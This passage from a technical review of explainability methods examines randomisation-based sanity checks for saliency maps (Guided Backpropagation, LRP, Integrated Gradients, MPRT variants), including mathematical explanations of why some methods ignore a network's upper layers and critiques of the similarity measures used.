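The resemblance comes from multiplying by the input. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black (zero) and the rest are white. Make two maps by replacing the gradient each time with new random numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative. In both maps, every black pixel scores 0 and every white pixel has a nonzero score. The absolute rank correlation between the maps is about 0.98, because both rank all the white pixels above all the black ones. The signed rank correlation is 0, because a white pixel's sign in one map doesn't predict its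 sign in the other. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random vectors and found that the structure of the image dominated the product, especially for images with many zeros.

Integrated Gradients always gives a score of 0 to a pixel that equals its baseline, so the zeros are not an error. But the outline of a digit in such a map therefore gives no information about the network. That information is in the signs and relative sizes of the scores, and a heatmap of absolute values hides the signs.

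### Randomising the labels

The label randomisation test compares the saliency maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a second network trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 7 might have the label 2. Adebayo and colleagues trained the second network until its accuracy on the training images exceeded 95%. It could reach this only by memorising the images, and on new images it did no better than guessing.

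The motivating example is a network that diagnoses illnesses from CT scans. If randomly assigning the diagnoses left the explanations unchanged, they could not show how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the regions in the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so they would have looked plausible to a viewer. The Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in sign and still clearly showed the digit. They warn that an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

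Both tests have critics. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), for example, argue that the choice of tasks confounds the results. The next section examines this objection.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no network and no training data, so it cannot explain any network's prediction. But Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. It even marked the parts of an object that a person would expect a classifier to use. When they erased everything except the edges from an image and recomputed the maps, those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before.

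To see why edges appear in saliency maps, Adebayo et al. (2018) analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding filter positions are active. In a uniform region the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant there and changes only where the image changes.

A single row of pixels, $(0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)$, is enough to reproduce the effect. The filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, then subtracts 0.5 from the result. This gives $(-0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$, and the ReLU passes only the middle value. The gradient is therefore $(0, 0, -1, 1, 0, 0)$, which marks only the edge.

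The gradient is completely correct in this example because the network responds only to edges, so a map that looks like an edge map may still be faithful. But a plausible outline is not evidence of faithfulness, since a program with no access to the network can draw one. Testing whether a particular map depends on the network requires changing the network and checking whether the map changes.

### How Guided Backpropagation rebuilds the image

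Nie and colleagues proved that in a network with random weights, Guided Backpropagation returns approximately the input image. Their network has one convolutional layer with many filters, followed by a ReLU and a layer that computes the class logits. All its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

Consider one patch $y$ of the image and one filter $w$. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation use the filter only if it is active, meaning $w \cdot y > 0$. The active filters all point roughly towards $y$, some leaning to one side and some to the other. When one averages over many filters, counting the inactive ones as zero, the sideways parts cancel:

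$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w \cdot \mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The average filter is therefore a scaled copy of the patch. Each method then multiplies every active filter by a backward signal $v$, the weight connecting the filter to the class logit, and sums the results.

- The gradient uses every $v$. Positive and negative values are equally common, so the copies of the patch cancel and only noise remains.
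- Guided Backpropagation discards negative $v$. All the remaining terms have positive weights, so they add up to a copy of the patch.
- DeconvNet also discards negative $v$, but it includes the inactive filters. These point away from the patch and cancel the active ones, which leaves noise.

Repeating this for every patch and adding the overlapping copies approximately reproduces the image, whichever class is chosen. The result is not exact because the proof assumes that all patches have the same vector norm and ignores the borders of the image.

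DeconvNet needs max-pooling to recover the image. A pooling layer keeps the strongest response in each small region, and that response usually comes from an active filter, so pooling removes most of the inactive ones. This fits the earlier finding that DeconvNet did poorly on a network without max-pooling. Some inactive filters remain, which may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet's maps.

The noise also averages out with fewer filters when the filters are small. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand such filters are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every neuron has a weight for every pixel, so averaging out the noise takes far more neurons. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 neurons gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters, even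 though they had shrunk the image to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected one. The sharpness of the maps therefore depends partly on the architecture, even before training.

Training changes the map in one respect, by removing some of the background. Trained filters no longer point in all directions, and many in the first layer respond only to edges, so plain background activates few of them. Higher convolutional layers remove more of the background. As a result, Guided Backpropagation on a trained network gives a partial copy of the image, containing the parts that got through the convolutional layers. A plain edge detector does not remove background in this way, so the map does contain some information about the network.

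It contains very little about the class. Nie and colleagues found that in VGG-16, the neurons of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions of weights, so Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for each of them. Any positive combination of these maps, for any class, is again nearly the same map. Three experiments support this account:

- For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. It was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet.
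- They altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the other two hardly changed.
- They kept the trained weights up to the last block of convolutional layers and randomised those above. The Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same as with full training.

The first two experiments are better evidence against Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet than for the gradient. The distance between gradient maps was also large in a network with random weights, where the maps are noise. Gradients can differ even between two nearly identical photographs of the same class, so the new label may account for only part of the change in the panda's map.

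### Why long products of positive numbers lose the class

The z-plus rule of LRP fails for another reason. As described earlier, it passes relevance back from each neuron in proportion to the positive contributions the neuron received. One can write each layer's step as a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries. For a network with $n$ layers, the map is then

$$r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \, r_n$$

where $r_n$ contains the logit of the chosen class and zeros for all the others. The class enters the calculation only through $r_n$, so it can affect the map only if the product of matrices sends different starting vectors in different directions.

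Suppose every layer has two neurons with activation 1. One neuron in the layer above receives contributions of 2 and 1, and the other receives 1 and 2. Apart from a division by 3, which makes each column add up to one and has no effect on directions, the matrix for each layer is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

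The left and right columns are the maps for classes 1 and 2. The cosine of the angle between them measures how similar they are, and a cosine of 1 means they differ only in scale.

| Layers | Map for class 1, as shares | Map for class 2, as shares | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.444, 0.556 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 0.519, 0.481 | 0.481, 0.519 | 0.997 |

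Each further layer reduces the difference between the shares to a third of its previous size. After 16 layers, the number with weights in VGG-16, the shares would differ by about two parts in a hundred million, so both maps would show an even split between the inputs.

Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this for products in which the matrices can all be different. A column of a product $MA$ is a mixture of the columns of $M$. If $A$ has no negative entries, the mixture uses only positive weights, so the new columns must lie between the old ones. The cone that they span can therefore only narrow as one adds layers. In the limit all the columns point the same way, and the product has rank one:

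$$\prod_{l=1}^{\infty} Z_l = c\,\gamma^\top$$

Multiplying this matrix by any starting vector gives a multiple of $c$, so choosing another class or randomising the last layer can change only the map's scale or sign. Normalising the map for display removes the scale. The lower matrices still depend on the image and on the weights of the lower layers, which is why the map resembles the photograph rather than a fixed pattern.

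The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. Fully connected layers satisfy this. A convolutional layer mixes only nearby positions, so the maps for different classes become alike first within each small area and later across the whole image. The theorem describes an infinitely deep network, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far this convergence goes in real networks.

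Negative entries can prevent the collapse. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ has perpendicular columns, and so does every power of it. But a few negative entries may not be enough, as the measurements for some versions of LRP show.

### Which methods failed and which escaped

Sixt and colleagues tested methods that alter backpropagation, using 200 images for each of three networks. These were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. To measure the collapse directly, they replaced the signal at an upper layer with two unrelated random vectors, sent both back through the network, and recorded the cosine between them at every layer. If the cosine approaches 1, the signal at the upper layer no longer affects the direction of the result.

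| Method | Do the random signals become alike? |
|---|---|
| LRP with $\alpha = 1, \beta = 0$ (the z-plus rule), Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation | Yes, as the theorem predicts |
| LRP with $\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$ | Yes, despite some negative entries |
| LRP with $\alpha = 5, \beta = 4$ | Less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the signal in noisy activations | Yes |
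| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad, which discard weak or negative signals | Yes, but the theorem does not cover them |
| LRP with the epsilon rule and negligible $\epsilon$ | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |

In the methods that collapsed, the cosine reached at least 0.99. The z-plus rule exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. Sixt and colleagues found the same grouping when they tested real classes, comparing each map for the correct class with a map for a random one. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that collapsed, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On VGG-16, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph were almost identical.

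The epsilon rule remains sensitive to the model's weights because it is equivalent to gradient times input on a ReLU network, and the gradient includes negative weights. DeepLIFT remains sensitive because its positive and negative signals can influence each other during the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by building a version of DeepLIFT that kept the two kinds of signal apart, and it lost that sensitivity, as they had predicted. This is stronger evidence for the cause than the comparison between methods, because only one part of the method changed.

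The evidence that PatternAttribution collapses is weaker. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must, and they relied on measurements with a single set of estimated patterns. Gradient methods such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients avoid this problem, as do Grad-CAM and methods that only run the network, such as LIME, though they may still fail in other ways.

Users of LRP had already noticed that its maps were insensitive to the class and proposed repairs. One common repair uses the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers and an $\alpha\beta$-rule for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the resulting maps change when the weights are random. According to Sixt and colleagues, however, the upper layers mostly make whole regions brighter or darker and cannot change which details stand out within a region. On ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layers have a grid of only 7 by 7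 positions, this repair does not prevent the collapse. Another repair subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. This shows the small remaining difference but does not restore the information lost in the backward pass.

Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why so many people used these methods without noticing the problem: users could easily blame the network for a strange map, and standard image collections mostly show one object per picture. If a photograph contains only a dog, a map that outlines the dog for every class looks right. They also think the fault may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local details are enough to predict the disease and there is little conflicting evidence to separate.

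### An account in terms of alignment

The proofs above leave a gap. Nie and colleagues' argument covers Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet, and the matrix theorem covers the z-plus rule, yet the maps from both groups look alike. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad, the z-plus rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition. They measure the alignment of a map $R$ with the input $x$ by the cosine between them:

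$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x \rangle}{\|R\|\,\|x\|}$$

All four methods remove some terms from the ordinary backward pass. Guided Backpropagation removes negative signals, RectGrad removes signals whose product with the activation is below a threshold, and the z-plus rule removes negative weights. Zheng and colleagues show that each removal increases the inner product between the backward signal and the activations of the layer below. They call any rule with this property a negative filtering rule.

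Two theorems connect this property to how the maps look. The first concerns a network with one hidden layer, many neurons and random weights. If the weight vectors are equally likely to point in every direction, a negative filtering rule returns approximately the input. This generalises Nie and colleagues' result for independent normal weights, which are one way to meet that condition.

The second theorem shows that if the signal arriving at a hidden layer is already aligned with that layer's activations, the signal one layer down is at least as well aligned with the input as it would be if the arriving signal were random. Alignment in the upper layers therefore helps alignment in the lower ones. Randomising the upper weights hardly changes the map, because random weights also produce aligned signals.

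Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16 with weights from three distributions. A normal distribution and a uniform distribution on a ring, both of which favour no direction, gave similar alignment. Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours some directions, gave clearly worse alignment. Nie and colleagues proved only that normal weights are sufficient, so their theorem makes no prediction about other distributions. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless present their results as refuting Nie and colleagues' theory, which they say predicts that the normal distribution should beat both alternatives.

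In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues set most of a layer's weights to zero instead of randomising them. In a fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons. The maps then lost much of their content, although randomising the same weights had left them largely intact. The maps can therefore respond to sufficiently drastic changes in the upper layers. This result is less clearly a problem for the matrix theorem, which excludes matrices with columns of zeros and takes effect only gradually across a convolutional network. The upper layers could still blank out whole regions of a map without affecting the details elsewhere.

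They also tested whether the maps survive randomisation because a few large activations dominate them. Starting from a high layer, they sent back only the largest 10% of the activations, and then only the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two maps were nearly the same, so the size of the activations does not seem to be the cause.

The alignment theory covers more methods than the matrix theorem and needs weaker assumptions about random weights than Nie and colleagues' proof. It is less certain to apply to trained networks, because the second theorem requires a layer's weight vectors to be perpendicular and equally long, which was nearly true of the random VGG-16 but not of the trained one. The trained network's maps were also less aligned with the image, as one would expect if training makes the filters selective.

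Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the information a network uses for its decision, and should not be read as scores of importance. They fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a network trained on CIFAR-10, as if the maps were photographs. The network's original prediction was more likely to be correct when its response to the map was similar to its response to the original image. The maps therefore seem to preserve something useful about what passes through the network. But they stay nearly the same when computed for another class, so "information used for the decision" is too strong a description. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the map will outline both animals and give little indication of which one led to the prediction.

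## What passing or failing a randomisation test shows

Guided Backpropagation fails the model randomisation test because its maps barely change when random numbers replace the weights in a network's upper layers. Critics of the test say that such results depend on the task, the data, the similarity measure, which layers experimenters randomise and how they treat the signs of the scores. If they are right, some methods may have failed unfairly or passed too easily.

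### Signs and scaling

Integrated Gradients can pass or fail depending on whether the experimenter keeps the signs of its scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Integrated Gradients passed when Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading test with signed scores. This fits the original study, in which the rank correlation between signed scores fell to about zero while the measures that ignored signs stayed high.

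The pass is valid because a negative score means that the feature lowered the output, but it does not extend to heatmaps of absolute values. The sign does not have this meaning for some other methods. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) take absolute values for SmoothGrad and saliency (gradient) maps, and keep the signs for Integrated Gradients and LRP.

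The test result also depends on how the maps are scaled. The original study rescaled each map by its most extreme values, so one outlying pixel could set the scale. If 9,999 pixels score 1 or −1 and one scores 100, dividing by the maximum shrinks the others to 0.01 or −0.01. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the average squared score, which is about 1.41 here and leaves the other pixels at about 0.71 or −0.71.

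### The choice of task

If a picture contains a single digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. Their maps would then look alike even if the attribution method were perfect. Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding, because the task determines both the images and what the trained network learns. Their remedy is to consider several tasks for the same image $x$:

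$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big[\,S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\,\big]$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and $S$ is the map. A method depends on the model if $\Lambda(x)$ is not zero.

They built tasks in which they knew what a trained network should ignore:

- In one, half of the MNIST digits lost their bottom half, and the network had to tell damaged digits from intact ones.
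- In another, some digits shared the picture with a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy.
- In a third, each picture placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, and never from the group that included baboon. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

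In the examples Yona and Greenfeld show for the two-object tasks, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that decided the label. On the paired photographs, the maps covered both halves when the network was random or had not yet learned the task. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation, but they base this on example maps and report no similarity scores.

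The result supports Guided Backpropagation less than it seems to. The method's maps show what passes through the convolutional layers, and a network that never needs to recognise baboons can learn to filter them out in those layers. The experiment compared different networks, so it did not address the earlier finding that maps for two classes in the same network are nearly identical. A network that had to recognise both espressos and baboons would be a harder test. The revised criterion is also easy to satisfy, since a difference on one task can make $\Lambda(x)$ nonzero even if the maps are identical on all the others. Yona and Greenfeld themselves suspect that the requirement is too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

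### Images and text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) looked at how much of the similarity between maps from before and after randomisation comes from multiplying by the input. They compared the usual form of Integrated Gradients with a version that drops the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ and keeps only the average gradient along the path. On the Inception image network, the maps without the factor looked random once they had randomised the top few blocks, while the usual maps still showed the object. The SSIM (structural similarity) between these maps and the originals was almost twice as high with the factor as without it.

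Kokhlikyan and colleagues then tested BERT, a language model, trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. This time, randomisation completely changed the attributions from both versions of Integrated Gradients, with a median cosine similarity near zero. The researchers explain that the numbers lack the visible structure of a photograph, and that positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. They conclude that attributions respond more to randomisation in text than in images.

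That conclusion rests partly on comparing two different measures, SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The paper also reports Spearman's rank correlation for both, and its median was close to zero in each case. The samples were also small, with one example in the main experiments and ten in a follow-up. The evidence for the input factor's effect is better because it comes from the same network and the same measure. The paper recommends comparing maps with and without the factor, but without it the scores no longer satisfy completeness and measure sensitivity instead of contribution.

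### Noise can pass

The most damaging objection concerns the similarity measure. For two maps $A$ and $B$, the SSIM in each window is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = m \cdot \frac{C_2 + 2c}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ compares the average scores of the two maps and equals 1 if they are the same, $c$ is the covariance, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant ($m$ contains another, $C_1$). If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero. Since $m$ has a magnitude of at most 1, the SSIM is then no larger in magnitude than

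$$\frac{C_2}{v_A + v_B + C_2}$$

For scores between 0 and 1, the usual value of $C_2$ is 0.0009. If both variances are 0.01, the bound on SSIM for uncorrelated maps is $0.0009 / 0.0209 \approx 0.043$. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore pass with an excellent score. Binder and colleagues prove that no pair of maps with non-negative covariance has a lower expected SSIM than an uncorrelated pair with the same means and variances.

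Noise can also improve the score of a method whose maps do contain information. Suppose two maps have equal means, variances of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.005. Their SSIM is $0.0109 / 0.0209 \approx 0.52$. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.03 to each map leaves the covariance unchanged but raises both variances to 0.04, so the SSIM falls to $0.0109 / 0.0809 \approx 0.13$. The method appears far more sensitive to the weights, although the noise has only made its maps harder to read.

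The constant in SSIM can cause the opposite error when maps are nearly flat. Two unrelated maps with equal means and variances of 0.0001 have an SSIM of $0.0009 / 0.0011 \approx 0.82$. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM's smooth, largely blank maps seemed to change so little on this measure.

Changing the measure does not remove the problem, because unrelated maps have a rank correlation of about zero, which also counts as a perfect pass. With the scaling Binder and colleagues use, the average squared difference between unrelated maps with means near zero is about 2. The differences for their gradient and Integrated Gradients maps were close to that value. They suspect noise is the cause, because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary almost randomly from one input to the next. But maps that responded fully to the new weights could also differ by about 2, so the test result does not show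 which explanation is right.

### What remains after randomising the top layers

The cascading test randomises layers from the output down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. Binder and colleagues write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the trained lower layers and $g$ the random upper ones. If $\phi$ does not depend on a feature, neither does the output, whatever $g$ is. For example, if $\phi(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 + x_2$, a faithful method must give $x_3$ a score of 0 both before and after the randomisation. Similarly, if the lower layers are unaffected by a large area of plain sky in a photograph, a faithful map would be blank there both times, which makes the two maps more alike.

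Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups of equal size feed a neuron, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. After random weights with mean zero replace the trained ones, suppose the stronger group's total contribution is positive. By the theorem of Binder and colleagues, the probability that the weaker group's total exceeds it is at most

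$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan(10)}{\pi} \approx 0.032$$

The parts of the image that strongly activate $\phi$ are therefore likely to stand out in the new map too. The theorem covers one neuron at a time, though estimates from the activations of three trained networks also gave low probabilities. The theorem concerns only the size of the contributions. Their signs can still change, which is another reason to keep the signs.

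Binder and colleagues illustrate the argument by randomising everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 with five random seeds. In the LRP maps, a fish's outline, a golf flagstick and the features of a face remained visible, while the lake, grass and skin remained blank. A map of the activations at layer 12 already showed much the same pattern. But these are only a few pictures from LRP, whose sensitivity is in dispute. The version they used gives extra weight to positive contributions, which may explain some of the persistence.

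Their evidence from ResNet-34 is more convincing because part of it requires no attribution method. This network has skip connections, which copy a signal past a group of layers and add it back in. After randomising a single layer, they plotted the 1,000 class logits before and after for each of three photographs and found a significant correlation. Near the layer, the network behaves like a sum,

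$$\hat f(x; \theta) = A(x; \theta) + B(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the random weights and $B$ for what the skip connection carries. If an attribution method satisfies linearity, its map is also a sum, and the part for $B$ should not change. Their LRP maps behaved in this way, with the part that passed through the skip connection remaining practically unchanged.

This defence works better for randomising one layer than for the cascading test. Hedström and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy fell to chance after they randomised a single layer, whether they started from the top or the bottom. A skip connection is not enough to explain why a map for "dog" would stay exactly the same after that point. The argument from lower layers explains why some pixels should stay blank, but not why the credit should be divided in the same way among the rest. It also doesn't apply to experiments that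 leave the weights unchanged, such as the one that produced near-identical z-plus maps for a cat and a spaniel.

Binder and colleagues add that nobody deploys a network with random upper layers, so it is unclear what practical property the test measures. But a control can be useful without being realistic, because a method that cannot distinguish a trained classifier from a random one is unlikely to reveal subtler differences between two trained ones.

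### The conflict with occlusion tests

A conflict between two kinds of test prompted these arguments. Binder and colleagues tested attribution methods on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. In the randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The researchers then replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the predicted probability fell. On this occlusion test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient methods.

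Binder and colleagues attribute the conflict to noise and to the structure that survives in the lower layers. Both explanations are plausible, but the occlusion result does not show that the randomisation test was wrong about Guided Backpropagation. In a photograph of one object, blurring that object will usually lower the probability of the correct class. A map that outlines the object for every class could therefore score well on the occlusion test and still be useless for explaining why the network chose one class over another. Binder and colleagues also concede that occlusion creates partly implausible images and that its results depend on how the images are altered. Several of them helped invent LRP, which is a reason to look for independent replication but does not show that their mathematics is wrong.

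### Two repairs

Hedström and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Binder's, designed two new versions of the test. They call the original the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT).

Smooth MPRT tries to remove the noise before comparing maps. The experimenter makes $N$ noisy copies of the image, computes a map for each copy, and averages the maps. The same steps with the randomised network give a second average, and the score is the similarity $\rho$ (here SSIM) between the two:

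$$q = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat a_i\right)$$

The scores changed little beyond $N = 50$. Smooth MPRT also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so trained lower layers no longer preserve the structure of the image.

Efficient MPRT compares only the trained network with a completely random one, and it replaces similarity with a measure of complexity. The experimenter sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$, where $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. The result is the relative increase

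$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat a) - \xi(a)}{\xi(a)}$$

If 90% of the pixels in the first map fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.325. If the second map splits them evenly between the two bins, its entropy is 0.693 and $q$ is about 1.13. A method that always returns random numbers produces maps with the same high entropy both times, so it correctly scores about zero.

| Test | What it compares | Order of randomisation | Effect on the ranking |
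|---|---|---|---|
| Original MPRT | Similarity of single maps | From the output down | Gradient methods do better than Guided Backpropagation |
| Smooth MPRT | Similarity of averaged maps | From the input up | Gradient methods lose ground, while Guided Backpropagation barely changes |
| Efficient MPRT | Entropy before and after | All layers at once | Guided Backpropagation moves above the gradient and SmoothGrad |

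Averaging slightly narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods. The largest difference in SSIM fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains some of the gap but apparently not most of it, although averaging 50 copies may not remove all the noise. Changing only the order of randomisation made all the methods look more sensitive but changed their ranking only slightly.

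Both repairs also make it harder to detect the fault that the original test revealed. Randomising from the bottom, or randomising every layer, destroys the lower-layer filters that Guided Backpropagation depends on, so its maps will change even if the method ignores the upper layers. Its higher rank under Efficient MPRT is therefore not evidence that it explains the choice of class.

Efficient MPRT also misses changes in where the scores are, because entropy doesn't depend on their location. If a trained network's map highlights a cat and a random network's map highlights an equally large dog with the same distribution of scores, $q$ is 0 even though the maps highlight completely different regions. In some of the experiments, LRP with the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below random attributions, though by small margins. Smooth MPRT tests an averaged map, but a user who runs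 the plain gradient once will see all the noise.

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether each test's results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the two new versions scored best in all 16 combinations of network, data and methods, but the scores were between 0.55 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and many of the differences were small. No attribution method was consistently best. Every method's explanations changed to some extent, so all the methods passed when the only criterion was whether the weights had any effect.

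### How researchers use the test now

The test has spread beyond classifiers. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied it to networks that find objects and draw boxes around them. They tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. For 15 detections, they judged by eye how the maps from a random network looked and gave each combination a score of up to 7:

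| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, both versions | Integrated Gradients, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method, and call EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable of the three detectors. The first conclusion needs qualifying because Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method's perfect score on that detector is really a score for the plain gradient. The second conclusion goes further than the test supports, because a map can respond to the weights without helping anyone understand the detector.

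The example also shows how loosely people can define a pass. Under one criterion, a change in the range of the scores counts towards a pass, but the collapsed LRP maps described earlier can also change in scale while highlighting the same pixels. With Faster R-CNN, the random network's Guided Backpropagation maps showed a checkerboard pattern that kept the SSIM high. The paper says that all the methods pass, but some of its captions say that Faster R-CNN fails.

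In January 2026, Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, used the test on new methods of their own. They rewrite a ReLU network as the difference between two networks that have no negative weights. SplitLRP then applies the epsilon rule of LRP to this pair, while SplitCAM combines the pair's activations and gradients. They re-initialised only the last three layers of VGG-16, the fully connected ones, and compared the maps using SSIM, rank correlation and HOG (which compares the directions of edges):

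| Method | HOG | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four settings | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |
| SplitCAM, six settings | 0.72–0.80 | 0.10–0.73 | 0.15–0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Lower SSIM or rank correlation means greater sensitivity to the weights, although the arrows in the paper's results table point the other way, which contradicts its text. SplitLRP looks more sensitive than Integrated Gradients when measured by SSIM, but its rank correlation indicates that its maps order the pixels almost exactly as before randomisation. A change in contrast could lower the SSIM without altering that order.

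Zimmermann and Loho acknowledge that SplitLRP is fairly insensitive and attribute this to its non-negative weights, which make gradients explode. The theorem about products of non-negative matrices suggests a more direct cause, since such products gradually lose the information about which class the map is for. Zimmermann and Loho also claim that SplitCAM and another of their methods depend on the weights more strongly than all the baselines do, particularly by rank correlation and SSIM. The SSIM values support this claim, but the rank correlations don't, because most settings of SplitCAM score higher than Integrated Gradients, which scores 0.10. Even the SSIM comparison is the kind of ranking that Binder and colleagues warned against in a paper that Zimmermann and Loho cite.

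### What a pass or a fail permits

Failing the test is a good reason to reject a method for tasks that depend on the randomised weights, such as finding out why a network confused two breeds of dog. One should first check that the code works, that the comparison kept the signs of the attribution scores if they are meaningful, and that the network's output changed. The method may still have other uses. SplitLRP's highest-scoring pixel lay inside the object in 87% of the test images in its best setting, so its maps might help to locate objects even though they barely respond to the last three layers.

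Passing supports a much weaker conclusion than failing. It shows that randomisation changed the map, but the change may be noise, and even a systematic change may be wrong. For example, multiplying every gradient score by −1 reverses every claim about what raises or lowers the output, but it leaves the rank correlation between the trained and random maps unchanged, so the reversed gradient passes whenever the original does.

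For the same reason, a lower similarity score does not make one passing method better than another. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect. They suggest that a finer comparison could leave out features that the lower layers ignore and anything that passes through skip connections, but these corrections would depend on the architecture. Ranking the methods that pass requires evidence about which features the trained network uses.

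## Removing inputs and measuring the change in the output

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses a feature is to remove the feature and run the network again. A removal test evaluates a whole attribution by removing features in order of their scores, on the assumption that removing the highest-scoring features should change the output most. The test works for any attribution method and doesn't require a set of correct scores for comparison. But a network built for 224 by 224 images always needs 224 by 224 pixels, so the experimenter has to replace the removed pixels with other values, and the choice of values affects the results a great deal.

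### Pixel flipping

An early test for black-and-white images simply flipped pixels from one value to the other. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. An attribution puts the locations in an image in order, starting with the highest-scoring location $r_1$. The test then alters one location at a time:

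$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

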